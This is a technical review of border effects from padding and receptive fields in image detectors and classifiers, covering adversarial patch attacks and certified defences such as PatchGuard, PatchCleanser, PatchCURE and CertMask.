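To separate the effect of padding from the content of road scenes, Alsallakh and colleagues gave the network an input of all zeros. The first layer's average map was uniform, because padding zeros with more zeros changes nothing. But a layer also adds constants to its outputs, so the second layer's padding placed zeros around nonzero values. That layer's average map had a one-pixel border, darker on the left and brighter on the other three sides. The border grew thicker in later layers, and at about the eighth it began to spread inwards as visible lines.

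These lines affected the scores. In a band near the top of the image, the "background" score was higher than elsewhere and the "traffic light" score was lower, even though the input was empty.

The researchers then took a road scene with a clearly visible traffic light in that band. The detector gave the light a score of 7 per cent, far below the cutoff for reporting it. When they shifted the whole scene up or down so that the light left the band, its score was high. They also mapped the scores for a series of images, each with one traffic light in a different location. The detector failed exactly in that band. Since the light stayed the same, its position must have caused the failure.

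Mirror padding fills the border with a reflection of the values next to it. Switching to this padding made the scores much more even across the image, and the detector could find traffic lights in the former blind spot. Alsallakh and colleagues then retrained the detector with mirror padding and compared the two versions by average precision, a standard score that is higher when a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

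| Required overlap | Zero padding | Mirror padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 0.90 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

The gain is larger at 0.50 than at 0.20, which fits the paper's finding that the artifacts also distorted the positions of the boxes. At 0.90 both versions fail almost completely. The table gives results for the whole image, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the blind spot.

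### Padding on one side only

The right and bottom edges remained difficult even with mirror padding, because the size of the input made the padding uneven. For example, with one pixel of padding on each side, an image 224 pixels wide becomes 226 columns wide. A 3×3 kernel with a stride of 2 starts at columns 1, 3, 5 and so on, and its last position covers columns 223 to 225. It never reaches column 226, so the layer uses the padding on the left but not on the right.

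An image 225 pixels wide has a padded width of 227. The last position now covers columns 225 to 227, so the kernel uses the padding on both sides.

In general, a layer of this kind with $m$ output columns uses its padding evenly when the input width is

$$2(m-1) + 3 - 2 = 2m - 1$$

The width therefore has to be odd at every such layer. Many common classifiers halve the resolution five times. An input of 224 pixels gives them widths of 224, 112, 56, 28 and 14, which are all even, so the padding is lopsided every time. An input of 225 gives 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15, which are all odd. (Networks such as VGG, which shrink their maps by 2×2 pooling without padding, need even widths, and for them 224 is a good size.)

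During training at 224 pixels, the kernels meet zeros on their left and top sides more often than on the other two, and their average weights become lopsided as well. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five classifiers at 225 pixels on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The extra row and column held a constant and no new image content. Most of the asymmetry disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly:

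| Network | 224×224 | 225×225 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% |

The gains are only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, but all five networks improved. ImageNet is also a mild test of border effects, because its main objects are mostly far from the border.

### Filters that respond to padding

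A line of zeros also marks where the border is, and some filters learn to respond to it. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) searched for such filters in three widely used classifiers. They compared each filter's outputs along the border with its most extreme outputs elsewhere, to exclude ordinary edge detectors. They found 81 padding-aware filters in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet, or about 2 per cent of the filters they examined. A slightly looser cutoff raises the ResNet-50 count to 193.

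They then replaced the zeros with reflected values in only the 81 filters in ResNet-50, without retraining. The average probability changed for every class, rising by 10 per cent for "cheetah" and falling by 9 per cent for "drum". Making the same change to 81 other filters chosen at random had little effect on most classes.

The network's decisions changed much less. Of the 5,000 images whose outputs shifted most, only 67 received a different label. A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so a small shift seldom changes the result. A detector compares each score with a fixed cutoff, so it may be more sensitive to small shifts, but Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did not test detectors.

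Networks can also learn to compensate for padding, so zero padding does not have to produce a blind spot as severe as the one in the traffic-light detector. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) compares several kinds of padding in a network that sharpens low-resolution images. After training, the error near the border was about the same for all of them, although overall error was slightly higher with zero padding.

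### Detection from the border to the centre

In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how common weak detection near the border is. They divided each image into a small central rectangle and four rectangular rings around it. From the outside in, these five zones cover 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 per cent of the image. They assigned each object to the zone that contains the centre of its bounding box and computed average precision for each zone.

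They tested 13 versions of 10 detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Some of these detectors, such as RetinaNet, GFocal, VFNet and YOLOv5, score a dense grid of positions. Others, such as DETR and Sparse R-CNN, work with a small set of candidate objects, and the Cascade R-CNN family narrows down many candidates in stages. Four of the results were:

| Detector | Whole image | Outermost zone | Central zone |
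|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 40.1 | 29.8 | 45.7 |
| GFocal (ResNet-50) | 40.1 | 31.1 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv5-m | 45.2 | 36.0 | 46.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 46.1 | 36.3 | 51.2 |

All 13 detectors did worst in the outermost zone. The gap between that zone and the centre ranged from 10.7 points for YOLOv5-m to 15.9 for DETR. DETR and GFocal have the same overall score, but GFocal is better near the border and DETR in the centre.

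The overall score overstates performance across most of the image. For every detector, it was higher than the score in any zone except the central 4 per cent. *Towards Spatial Equilibrium Object Detection* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, proposes weighting each zone's score by the zone's area, which lowers DETR's score from 40.1 to 35.3. The area-weighted score would be a better guide for a camera that has to find objects anywhere in its view.

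### What the controls rule out

Objects in the middle of a photograph tend to be larger, and large objects are easier to detect. Zheng and colleagues therefore compared only objects of similar size. The gap remained above 10 points, so size does not explain it.

To test position, they cut 14,976 objects out of test photographs, scaled them to the same size and placed them in a 3×3 grid on a black background. GFocal did not do best in the central cell and may have done worst there, so moving an object to the middle does not generally make it easier to detect.

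This result doesn't necessarily contradict the traffic-light experiment, because the test used a much coarser grid. Each cell is 200 pixels wide, so an object in the middle of an outer cell is 100 pixels from the edge, and the test could easily miss a narrow blind spot caused by padding. The result is still evidence against position as the main cause of the broad decline from centre to border.

Zheng and colleagues attribute that decline to differences between the objects themselves. When they compared the features that a detector computes for objects, border objects in the test photographs resembled border objects in the training photographs more than they resembled central ones. When the researchers put both kinds into the 3×3 grid, the detector found the originally central objects more easily in every position, with all five datasets.

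They also changed the padding in GFocal's final layers to a kind that treats all positions alike. The gap between the central and border scores shrank from 12.7 points to 10.8, but only because the central score fell more. The earlier layers kept their usual padding, so the experiment does not show how much padding contributes overall.

Comparing datasets suggests that the photographs matter more. The same kind of detector, GFocal, had a gap between centre and border of 23 points for photographs of fruit, 21.8 for PASCAL VOC and only 1.9 for photographs of people with and without helmets.

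### Cut-off objects and centred photographs

At least two things besides padding make objects near the border harder to detect. The frame may cut off part of an object, and no change to the network can recover the missing part. Training photographs also tend to have their subjects in the middle, so a network trains on fewer objects near the border.

The experiments in *Zone Evaluation* do not separate these two causes. A car cut off by the edge of a photograph is still incomplete when pasted into the middle of another image, so part of the difference between "central" and "border" objects may come from cut-off objects. Zheng and colleagues list occlusion and border effects among the factors they could not measure because the datasets lack the necessary labels. *BIV-Priv-Seg* (2024), a dataset of photographs taken by people with visual impairments, offers one way to separate the two causes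 because it records how much of the image border an object touches separately from the object's distance from the centre.

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) pasted complete objects into the centre or top-right corner of 224×224 images, so that none were cut off. When the objects were 56 pixels wide and on their original backgrounds, a ResNet-50 classifier was right 45.8 per cent of the time in the centre and 36.7 per cent in the corner. Size mattered more than position, as accuracy in the centre rose to 72.4 per cent when objects were 112 pixels wide.

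They then trained a ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of images for every combination of size, position and type of background. Its accuracy with the small objects rose to 62.3 per cent in the centre and 60.8 per cent in the corner. This removed most of the nine-point gap without changing the padding, so a lack of suitable training images may explain most of the difference for complete objects. However, the test used only one corner, and the training images had included objects in that same corner.

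Training also affects where in an image a detector performs well. Zheng and colleagues could make the detector GFocal do worse in the centre of the image than near the border by weakening the training signal in the centre. A milder adjustment that gave border objects more weight raised the score for the outermost region on PASCAL VOC from 34.3 to 37.6 and lowered the score for the central region from 56.1 to 55.4. On COCO, it raised the score for the outermost region by only 0.1.

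Developers can also correct the data before training. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes a system that has to detect objects equally well anywhere in the camera image. In the original data, 70 per cent of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre, so the developers created more images to even out the objects' positions.

### Border effects in newer models

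Padding still affects recent systems. *AdaSpot* (Xarles, Escalera and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds the exact moment of an event in sports video. The program scans each frame at low resolution, then chooses one region to examine in detail. Zero padding weakens the signal near the border, which biases the choice towards the centre. Replacing the zeros with values from the feature map raised average precision from 72.2 to 73.3 on tennis and from 51.0 to 53.0 on football, averaged over three training runs. The gains are modest, but a bias in choosing the region can keep an object out of the detailed view altogether.

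Mirror padding in the image data can also cause errors. *Finding the Reflection Point* (2025) examines photographs of workers in hard hats that had mirrored strips along their edges. The detector OWLv2 misinterpreted the distorted people in these strips, and cropping out the strips improved its results.

Vision transformers divide an image into patches. Even without padding, a border patch differs from the others because it has no neighbours on one side. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) tests four models whose attention uses only the distance and direction between patches. A simple classifier could identify the row or column of an edge patch from the features in an early layer 95 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 56 per cent for central patches. This shows that the border strongly affects the features, but not that the models miss objects there.

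*CIVET* (2025) tests models that answer questions about images by placing an object in each cell of a 9×9 grid and asking about its shape. The LLaVA-NeXT models were almost perfect in the lower part of the image but did worse in the top corners, while Molmo had trouble only in the top-right corner. *EventPrune* (2026) reports that a model of this type gives more attention to patches near the border than to central ones in all 28 of its layers. The two findings can both be true because more attention to a patch does not necessarily mean better recognition.

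Removing position information from a transformer can hurt its performance. *What DINO saw* (2026) reduced the positional bias in a popular vision transformer by changing how it encodes position, but the new version handled large objects less well. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) finds that models do better if they learn to use position when it helps predict the labels in a dataset.

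Map makers cut large satellite images into patches, and a model's predictions for each patch are usually least reliable near its border. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) recommends including some of the surrounding image with each patch and then discarding the outer predictions. A robot can do the same for patches away from the edge of a camera frame, but at the edge there is no surrounding image to include, so it has to turn the camera or use earlier frames.

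### Could an attacker use the border?

All of the missed objects described here were missed naturally or in controlled tests, without anyone trying to deceive the detectors. The experiments measure detection and classification, not what a robot does after missing an object.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that an attacker could place a row or column of zeros inside an image. This should activate the padding-aware filters and could have unpredictable effects. They didn't test the attack, but they recommend adding such lines at random during training as a defence.

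An attacker who can only arrange the scene would have to keep an object inside the blind spot. This is hard when the camera is on a moving car, because the object shifts from frame to frame. The traffic-light detector gave the same light a high score as soon as it left the band. A fixed camera is probably easier to exploit, since a still object stays in the same part of the image. The weakness could also be dangerous without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a fire detector that works well in the centre of its view but misses fires near the border.

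## Small receptive fields as a defence against adversarial patches

The zeros padded around an image disturb features well inside it because each layer passes the disturbance on. The effect of an adversarial patch spreads through a network in the same way, except that the attacker chooses the patch's values and position. The receptive field limits how far the effect can spread. ResNet-50's 483-pixel receptive field is more than twice as wide as its usual 224-pixel input. Even a field centred on the left edge of the image extends past the right edge, so a patch anywhere in the image can affect every final feature.

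Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, measured the effect on an undefended ResNet-50. They covered 3 per cent of each image with an adversarial patch and checked which class each final feature would indicate on its own, which they call a local prediction. The percentages of wrong predictions were:

| Images | Local, no patch | Local, with patch | Whole image, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
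| ImageNet | 59.9 | 84.4 | 99.9 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 15.3 | 56.4 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | 27.0 | 67.0 | 95.5 |

On ImageNette, 44 per cent of the local predictions were still right with the adversarial patch in place. Many features were probably too far from the patch to be strongly affected, as the effective receptive field would suggest. The network still misclassified 99 per cent of the images, because it averages its local features and the patch tended to produce values in some of them that were extreme enough to dominate the average.

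### Patches that act at a distance

Object detectors that process a whole image at once have the same weakness. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, optimized a single patch to make the detector YOLOv3 miss objects all over the image. The patch was 80 to 120 pixels wide in a 416-pixel image. With the patch at random positions, the detector's average precision on COCO fell from 55.4 to 13.8 per cent. They also printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam, and it suppressed detections of objects it did not cover. The patch had less effect on objects farther from it and did not suppress those the detector recognized with enough confidence.

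The drop to 13.8 per cent overstates the patch's effect at a distance, because a randomly placed patch sometimes covers part of an object and can also lower average precision by causing false detections on itself.

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, measured how a patch affects the detection of objects it does not cover. They put a 100-pixel patch in the top-left corner of a 416-pixel image, used only images in which no object of the target category overlapped it, and ignored false detections at the patch. For each of 20 categories, they optimized one patch on half of the images and tested it on the other half. The average precision of the detector YOLOv2 fell from 76.9 to 56.2 per cent. It fell from 79.3 to 29.7 for aeroplanes but only from 77.4 to 77.1 for dining tables. White squares and random noise in the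 same corner did not reduce precision, so the optimized pattern caused the damage. On road scenes, the attack lowered average precision from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

They then replaced the kernels in the network's later layers with 1×1 kernels, which do not widen the receptive field, and optimized new patches against the result. The average score was 59.55 without the patch and 59.57 with it. This is strong evidence that the patch had acted through the wide receptive field. But the narrower detector was hardly an improvement, because even without an attack it scored only three points higher than the ordinary detector did under attack.

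A milder remedy worked better. During training, Saha and colleagues penalized the detector whenever features outside an object's box influenced that object's score. The detector then scored 76.1 per cent on clean images and 64.8 per cent under attack. Because the penalty applies to the score's derivative, it shrinks the effective receptive field but not the theoretical one, which may be why the patch still did some harm.

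Networks that label every pixel of an image also respond to distant changes. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) tested this by adding imperceptible noise only to regions outside the target objects. It reports that the noise changed the objects' labels and that more accurate networks were more sensitive to it, while FCN, an older design, hardly reacted.

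Attacks of this kind do not always work in the physical world. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), patches inserted digitally into overhead images suppressed some detections outside the patch. The researchers then fixed a printed patch, four feet square, to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, but they could not find any frame in which it worked as intended.

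An attacker who knows that a defence recognizes or weakens patches can adapt to it. Saha and colleagues trained a network that spotted their patches 98 per cent of the time. When they optimized new patches to fool this network as well, it spotted 6 per cent, and the new patches did almost as much harm as the old ones. Blurring the image raised the score under attack from 56.2 to 71.5, but a patch they optimized to work despite the blur lowered it to 53.3. Certified robustness doesn't have this weakness, because the proof covers every attack within a stated class, including attacks not yet invented.

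### Local features in BagNet

Several certified defences start from a network that cannot combine distant parts of an image. One is BagNet, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019 to make a classifier's decisions easier to interpret. It has the structure of ResNet-50 but replaces many of the 3×3 kernels with 1×1 ones. Each final feature therefore depends on a square of the image only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. The network computes a score for every class from each square alone, then averages these scores over the image.

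A patch can corrupt only the features whose receptive fields it touches, and their number has a simple upper limit. Take one axis of the image. The receptive fields are $r$ pixels wide and start $s$ pixels apart, and the patch covers the $p$ pixels from position $a$ to position $a+p-1$. A field that starts at $x$ ends at $x+r-1$, so it touches the patch only if

$$a - r + 1 \le x \le a + p - 1$$

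This range contains $p+r-1$ whole numbers. The fields start only at every $s$-th position, so the number of fields that touch the patch along this axis is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

A square patch covering 2 per cent of a 224-pixel image is 32 pixels wide. BagNet has a stride of 8, so the patch can affect at most $48/8 = 6$ features per axis with a 17-pixel receptive field and $64/8 = 8$ with a 33-pixel field. ResNet-50 halves its resolution five times, which gives it a stride of 32 and a final map of 7×7 features. The formula gives a limit of 17 features per axis for ResNet-50, far more than the 7 in its map.

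| Network | Final feature map | Features a patch can affect | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 27×27 | 5×5 | 3% |
| BagNet-17 | 26×26 | 6×6 | 5% |
| BagNet-33 | 24×24 | 8×8 | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 7×7 | 7×7 | 100% |

The bound uses the theoretical receptive field, not the smaller effective one, because the proof has to hold for any pixel values.

### How PatchGuard masks the strongest evidence

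Limiting the number of corrupted features is not enough, because a few huge values can still outweigh all the others. PatchGuard therefore changes how the network adds up its local scores:

1. It sets negative scores to zero, so that a patch cannot cancel the evidence for the right class elsewhere in the image.
2. For each class, it slides a window across the feature map and finds the position with the most evidence for that class. The window is as large as the region a patch can corrupt, 6×6 features for BagNet-17 and a 2 per cent patch.
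3. It deletes the evidence for that class inside the window.
4. It adds up the remaining evidence and chooses the class with the highest total.

Suppose an image of a stop sign has twelve features in a row, and a patch can corrupt any three neighbouring ones. Each feature gives 3 points to "stop" and 1 point to "speed limit", so the totals are 36 and 12. The attacker changes three features so that each gives 0 points to "stop" and 100 to "speed limit". The totals are now 27 and 309, and an ordinary network would choose "speed limit". For each class, PatchGuard deletes the three neighbouring scores with the highest total. This removes 300 points from "speed limit", leaving 9, and 9 points from "stop", leaving 18. The answer is still "stop".

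A subtler patch would not help the attacker. Let $t$ be the evidence for a wrong class outside the corrupted window, $e$ the evidence that the attacker creates inside it, and $e'$ the evidence that PatchGuard deletes. The corrupted window is one of the windows PatchGuard considers, and it deletes the strongest, so $e'$ is at least as large as $e$. What remains is

$$t + e - e' \le t$$

In the example, "speed limit" can never score more than 9 points. The attacker can still reduce the evidence for the right class, at worst to zero inside the corrupted window, and PatchGuard will then delete another window of uncorrupted evidence. To certify an image, the defender calculates this worst case for every possible position of the patch and every wrong class. If the right class always scores highest, no patch of that size can change the prediction.

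Masking barely lowers accuracy on clean images. On ImageNette, Xiang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 95.5 per cent without masking and 95.0 per cent with it. They certified 86.7 per cent of images with masking but could not certify any without it, even though the receptive field was just as small.

### What the certificate proves and assumes

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the defended network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which there is also a proof that no attack within the assumptions can change the result. Such attacks therefore cannot reduce accuracy on that test set below this figure. An image without a proof may still be safe, because the calculation combines worst cases that a real patch may not be able to produce.

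The main proof for PatchGuard covers one square patch at any position. The defender must set a maximum patch size in advance, but setting it too high lowers certified accuracy only slightly. On ImageNette with a 1 per cent patch, certified accuracy fell from 89.0 to 86.0 per cent when the masks were large enough for a 4.5 per cent patch. The guarantee no longer holds if the patch is larger than the maximum. This matters for a moving camera, since a sticker that appears 32 pixels wide from 20 metres away appears about 64 pixels wide from 10 metres and covers four times the area.

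The proof applies to the image as the network receives it, so it holds whether the attacker printed the patch or inserted it digitally. But it assumes that everything outside the patch stays the same. A large object that casts a shadow or reflects light onto its surroundings may break this assumption, and faint noise across the whole image would break it.

Certification also needs the right label and a clean image, which a deployed system does not have. Certified accuracy estimates how often the defence will hold on similar images, but the system cannot use it to check whether the defence will hold on a given image. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence that can certify recovery after deployment for images that already contain a patch.

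### Choosing the size of the receptive field

For a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, PatchGuard reached 54.6 per cent clean accuracy and 26.0 per cent certified accuracy on ImageNet. Certified accuracy was 32.3 per cent for a 1 per cent patch and 19.7 per cent for a 3 per cent patch. Without an extra training stage in which the network learned to classify images with its strongest evidence masked, certified accuracy against the 2 per cent patch was 13.3 per cent.

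Xiang and colleagues also compared three sizes of receptive field. For CIFAR-10 they enlarged the images to 192×192 pixels, so a patch covering 6.2 per cent of the image was 48 pixels wide.

| Receptive field | ImageNette, clean | ImageNette, certified (2% patch) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified (6.2% patch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 91.8% | 82.8% | 75.0% | 37.5% |
| 17×17 | 95.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 26.8% |
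| 33×33 | 96.3% | 86.0% | 87.9% | 20.6% |

A wider receptive field improved clean accuracy on both datasets but sharply reduced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The bound on how many features a patch can corrupt helps explain this drop. With the 33-pixel field, the large patch can corrupt 10 of the 20 features along each axis, or a quarter of the map. With the 9-pixel field, it can corrupt 7 of 23, or about 9 per cent of the map. On ImageNette, where the patch was smaller, the 9-pixel field had the lowest clean and certified accuracy. The best field size depends on how large a patch the defender expects and how much detail the network needs to recognize an object.

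### Lost context, and a defence that masks the image

The main objection to this design is that local features lose context. BagNet-17 cannot use any relation between parts of an image more than 17 pixels apart, and adding up the scores discards where in the image each score came from. A traffic light and the lane it controls are usually much farther apart than that, so the defence may create a new blind spot.

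In the PatchGuard study, the undefended BagNet-17 classified 56.5 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.1 per cent for ResNet-50. In their later work on PatchCURE, Xiang and colleagues narrowed the gap with a newer training method, which raised accuracy to 67.3 per cent for BagNet-17 and 80.1 per cent for ResNet-50.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, avoids the loss by keeping a network with a wide receptive field and masking the image instead. Its masks are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. The network classifies the image once with each mask. If every mask gives the same label, the defence returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every other mask to it in turn. It returns the minority label only if all of these pairs give that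 label too, and otherwise returns the majority label.

This defence works for any image that the network classifies correctly under every pair of masks. When the first mask covers the patch, only clean pixels remain, so the network gives the right answer and keeps giving it whichever second mask is added. A wrong minority answer fails the second round because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right answer. The defence is slow because the network has to process the same image many times.

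### PatchCURE's trade-off

PatchCURE combines the two methods by dividing a network into two parts. The first part has a small receptive field and processes the image once. The defence then masks the resulting feature map, using the same bound to determine how much of it a patch could have corrupted. The second part has a wide receptive field and runs once for each combination of masks the defence needs. Dividing the network earlier preserves more context but increases the amount of repeated work.

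Xiang and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer on ImageNet, against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image. They kept the receptive fields small in the first part of the model by restricting attention to small groups of neighbouring image regions. They measured speed on one workstation graphics card.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
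| None | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| PatchCURE, small fields in all 12 attention layers | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, small fields in the first 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCURE, masks on the image | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The fastest version is about as quick as the undefended transformer, but its clean accuracy is 5.4 points lower. Raising certified accuracy from 44.2 to 61.6 per cent makes the defence almost 100 times slower. At two images per second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 7 metres between images.

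Within PatchCURE, widening BagNet's receptive field from 17 to 45 pixels raised clean accuracy from 65.4 to 72.4 per cent and lowered certified accuracy from 44.1 to 34.9 per cent. This is a fairer measure of the effect of a wider field than a comparison with the PatchGuard row, because PatchCURE also uses a different network, newer training and a different masking method. With the same 17-pixel field, PatchCURE's results were far above PatchGuard's.

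Some systems can accept a warning instead of the correct label. A defence called Minority Reports also classifies the image under many masks, but raises an alarm whenever the answers disagree. With this rule, the fastest PatchCURE version reached 64.7 per cent certified accuracy, compared with 44.2 per cent when it had to recover the correct label. However, clean accuracy fell from 78.3 to 64.7 per cent, because masks can change the answer even when there is no patch. An attacker could also use a patch to set off alarms, so the agent would need a safe way to respond to them.

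### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

Newer defences mostly keep the wide-field network and look for ways to mask the image that work better or need less computation. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one, placing the masks so that exactly $k$ of them cover the patch, wherever it is. The number of network runs then grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with its square. The paper reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's on ImageNet, ImageNette and CIFAR-10, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

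If the model's answers for the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly $k$ times, CertMask chooses that class. Otherwise it chooses the majority. The model should answer correctly under all $k$ masks that cover the patch. But an attacker who knows the rule might design a patch that leaves one of the other answers correct too. The right class would then appear $k+1$ times, and a wrong majority could win. The guarantee holds against such an attacker only if the proof excludes this case.

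*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tests PatchCleanser on German traffic signs with a 2.4 per cent patch. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7 and 4.8 per cent of the images, because the networks misclassified many signs once a mask covered part of them. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The improvement is large partly because the baseline networks had not been trained on masked images, whereas Lyu and colleagues, like PatchCleanser's developers, had fine-tuned theirs on images with missing pieces. The traffic-sign study used only 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once.

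Certified accuracy in that study was far below the accuracy under an actual attack. When normally trained networks used PatchCleanser, they classified 72.8 and 74.6 per cent of signs correctly with a patch in the image, although almost none of the images had a certificate. The researchers had optimized that patch against the undefended networks, so a patch optimized against the defence might reduce accuracy further. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compares defences that detect patches, and finds that the gap between certificates and success against actual attacks is much smaller on ImageNet than on traffic signs.

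These results don't show which defence is best, because they come from different datasets and patch sizes. Some also measure how often a defence recovers the right label, while others measure how often it detects an attack. The gain of "up to" 13.4 points is the largest from several comparisons, so it shouldn't be added to the 61.1 per cent in the PatchCURE table.

### From still images to acting agents

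PatchGuard, PatchCURE, CertMask and the traffic-sign defence were all tested on still images, with no agent acting on the predictions. The same proof could in principle cover a single decision by an agent with a few possible actions. For example, a network that chooses between going forward, left and right is a classifier with three classes, so a certificate would show that no patch of the stated size could change its choice for a given observation.

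A whole episode is harder to certify than a single observation. The attacker needs only one uncertified observation at a dangerous moment, and a single wrong action changes what the agent observes afterwards. Moving the camera may take the patch out of view, but it can also make the patch appear larger than the certificate allows. For a recurrent policy, the proof would also have to cover the memory, because a patch in one frame can affect the memory carried into the next.

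## Whether wider receptive fields make networks more robust

PatchGuard and PatchCURE keep receptive fields small so that an adversarial patch can corrupt only a few features. Other researchers have found that image classifiers with wider receptive fields are more robust, but they mostly tested different threats, such as hidden parts of an object, drawings in place of photographs, or faint changes to every pixel.

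The simplest way to widen a receptive field is to use larger kernels, but this takes much more computation in an ordinary convolutional layer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, calculate that going from 3×3 to 5×5 kernels in ResNet-50 raises the computation per image from 4.1 to 7.4 billion operations. Depthwise convolution avoids most of this increase by applying a separate kernel to each feature map instead of mixing all the maps.

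### A classifier with 31×31 kernels

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness*, tested RepLKNet-31B, a depthwise network with kernels as large as 31×31. They compared it with ResNet-50, BiT (which has 3×3 kernels) and two sizes of vision transformer, ViT-B and the much larger ViT-L. None of these models had adversarial training.

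To isolate the effect of kernel size, the researchers replaced all the large kernels with 3×3 ones and retrained the network with the same schedule and data augmentation. The first four rows of the table show scores on variants of ImageNet, where higher is better. The last row shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost when they blacked out the blocks of each image that held half of the information about the main object.

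| Test | 31×31 kernels | 3×3 kernels | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 29.4 | 14.6 | 26.7 |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur and other corruptions) | 49.2 | 39.1 | 42.2 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings and other renditions) | 43.9 | 32.9 | 38.0 |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside the known classes) | 78.9 | 51.6 | 68.0 |
| Accuracy lost with half the object hidden | 25.1 | 61.8 | 44.4 |

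The 3×3 version did worse than the transformer on every test, which is good evidence that the large kernels mattered. But shrinking the kernels also removed parameters, and Chen and colleagues do not report the smaller network's accuracy on ordinary photographs alongside these scores, so some of the loss could be because the network was weaker in general.

The comparisons on two more datasets, ImageNet-P and ImageNet-9, did not include the 3×3 version. ImageNet-P measures how often a model's prediction flips as a photograph goes through a sequence of small changes. RepLKNet scored 29.2, compared with 33.1 for ViT-L and 50.0 for BiT (lower is better). ImageNet-9 replaces the background behind an object. When the new background came from a random class instead of the object's own class, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for RepLKNet, 4.6 for BiT and 6.8 for ViT-L.

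RepLKNet also did better in the adversarial tests. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the model's error. With a shift of 0.3, RepLKNet still classified 35.7 per cent of images correctly, while ResNet and ViT failed completely. RepLKNet also outperformed both under strong versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time. In a third test, the researchers optimized adversarial images against ViT-B and showed them to the convolutional networks. At the smallest attack strength, these images fooled RepLKNet 39.2 per cent of the time, BiT 44.6 per cent and ResNet-50 47.7 per cent.

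However, Chen and colleagues did not report results for these attacks on the 3×3 version, so RepLKNet's advantage may come from something other than its kernels. FGSM is also a weak test because it takes only one step, and a model that resists it can still fail against a more thorough search.

### Diminishing returns from larger kernels

Chen and colleagues also varied only the kernel size in ConvNeXt-T, a small convolutional network. Increasing it from 3×3 to 51×51 raised accuracy from 79.4 to 81.6 per cent on ordinary ImageNet, from 5.2 to 10.7 per cent on ImageNet-A and from 28.9 to 31.8 per cent on ImageNet-R. Kernels of 13×13 already gave most of the gain, with 9.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-A.

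The size of the feature maps may explain why the gains level off. With a 224-pixel input, a standard ConvNeXt has maps 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells wide in its four stages. A 13×13 kernel covers the whole 7×7 map from any position, and a 31×31 kernel covers the whole 14×14 map. Larger kernels in those stages only add weights that always fall on padding.

Kernel size also does not predict which of two different designs is more robust. ConvNeXt-B, with 7×7 kernels, beat the larger-kernel RepLKNet-31B on ImageNet-A (33.9 to 29.4), ImageNet-R (45.5 to 43.9) and ImageNet-C (53.2 to 49.2).

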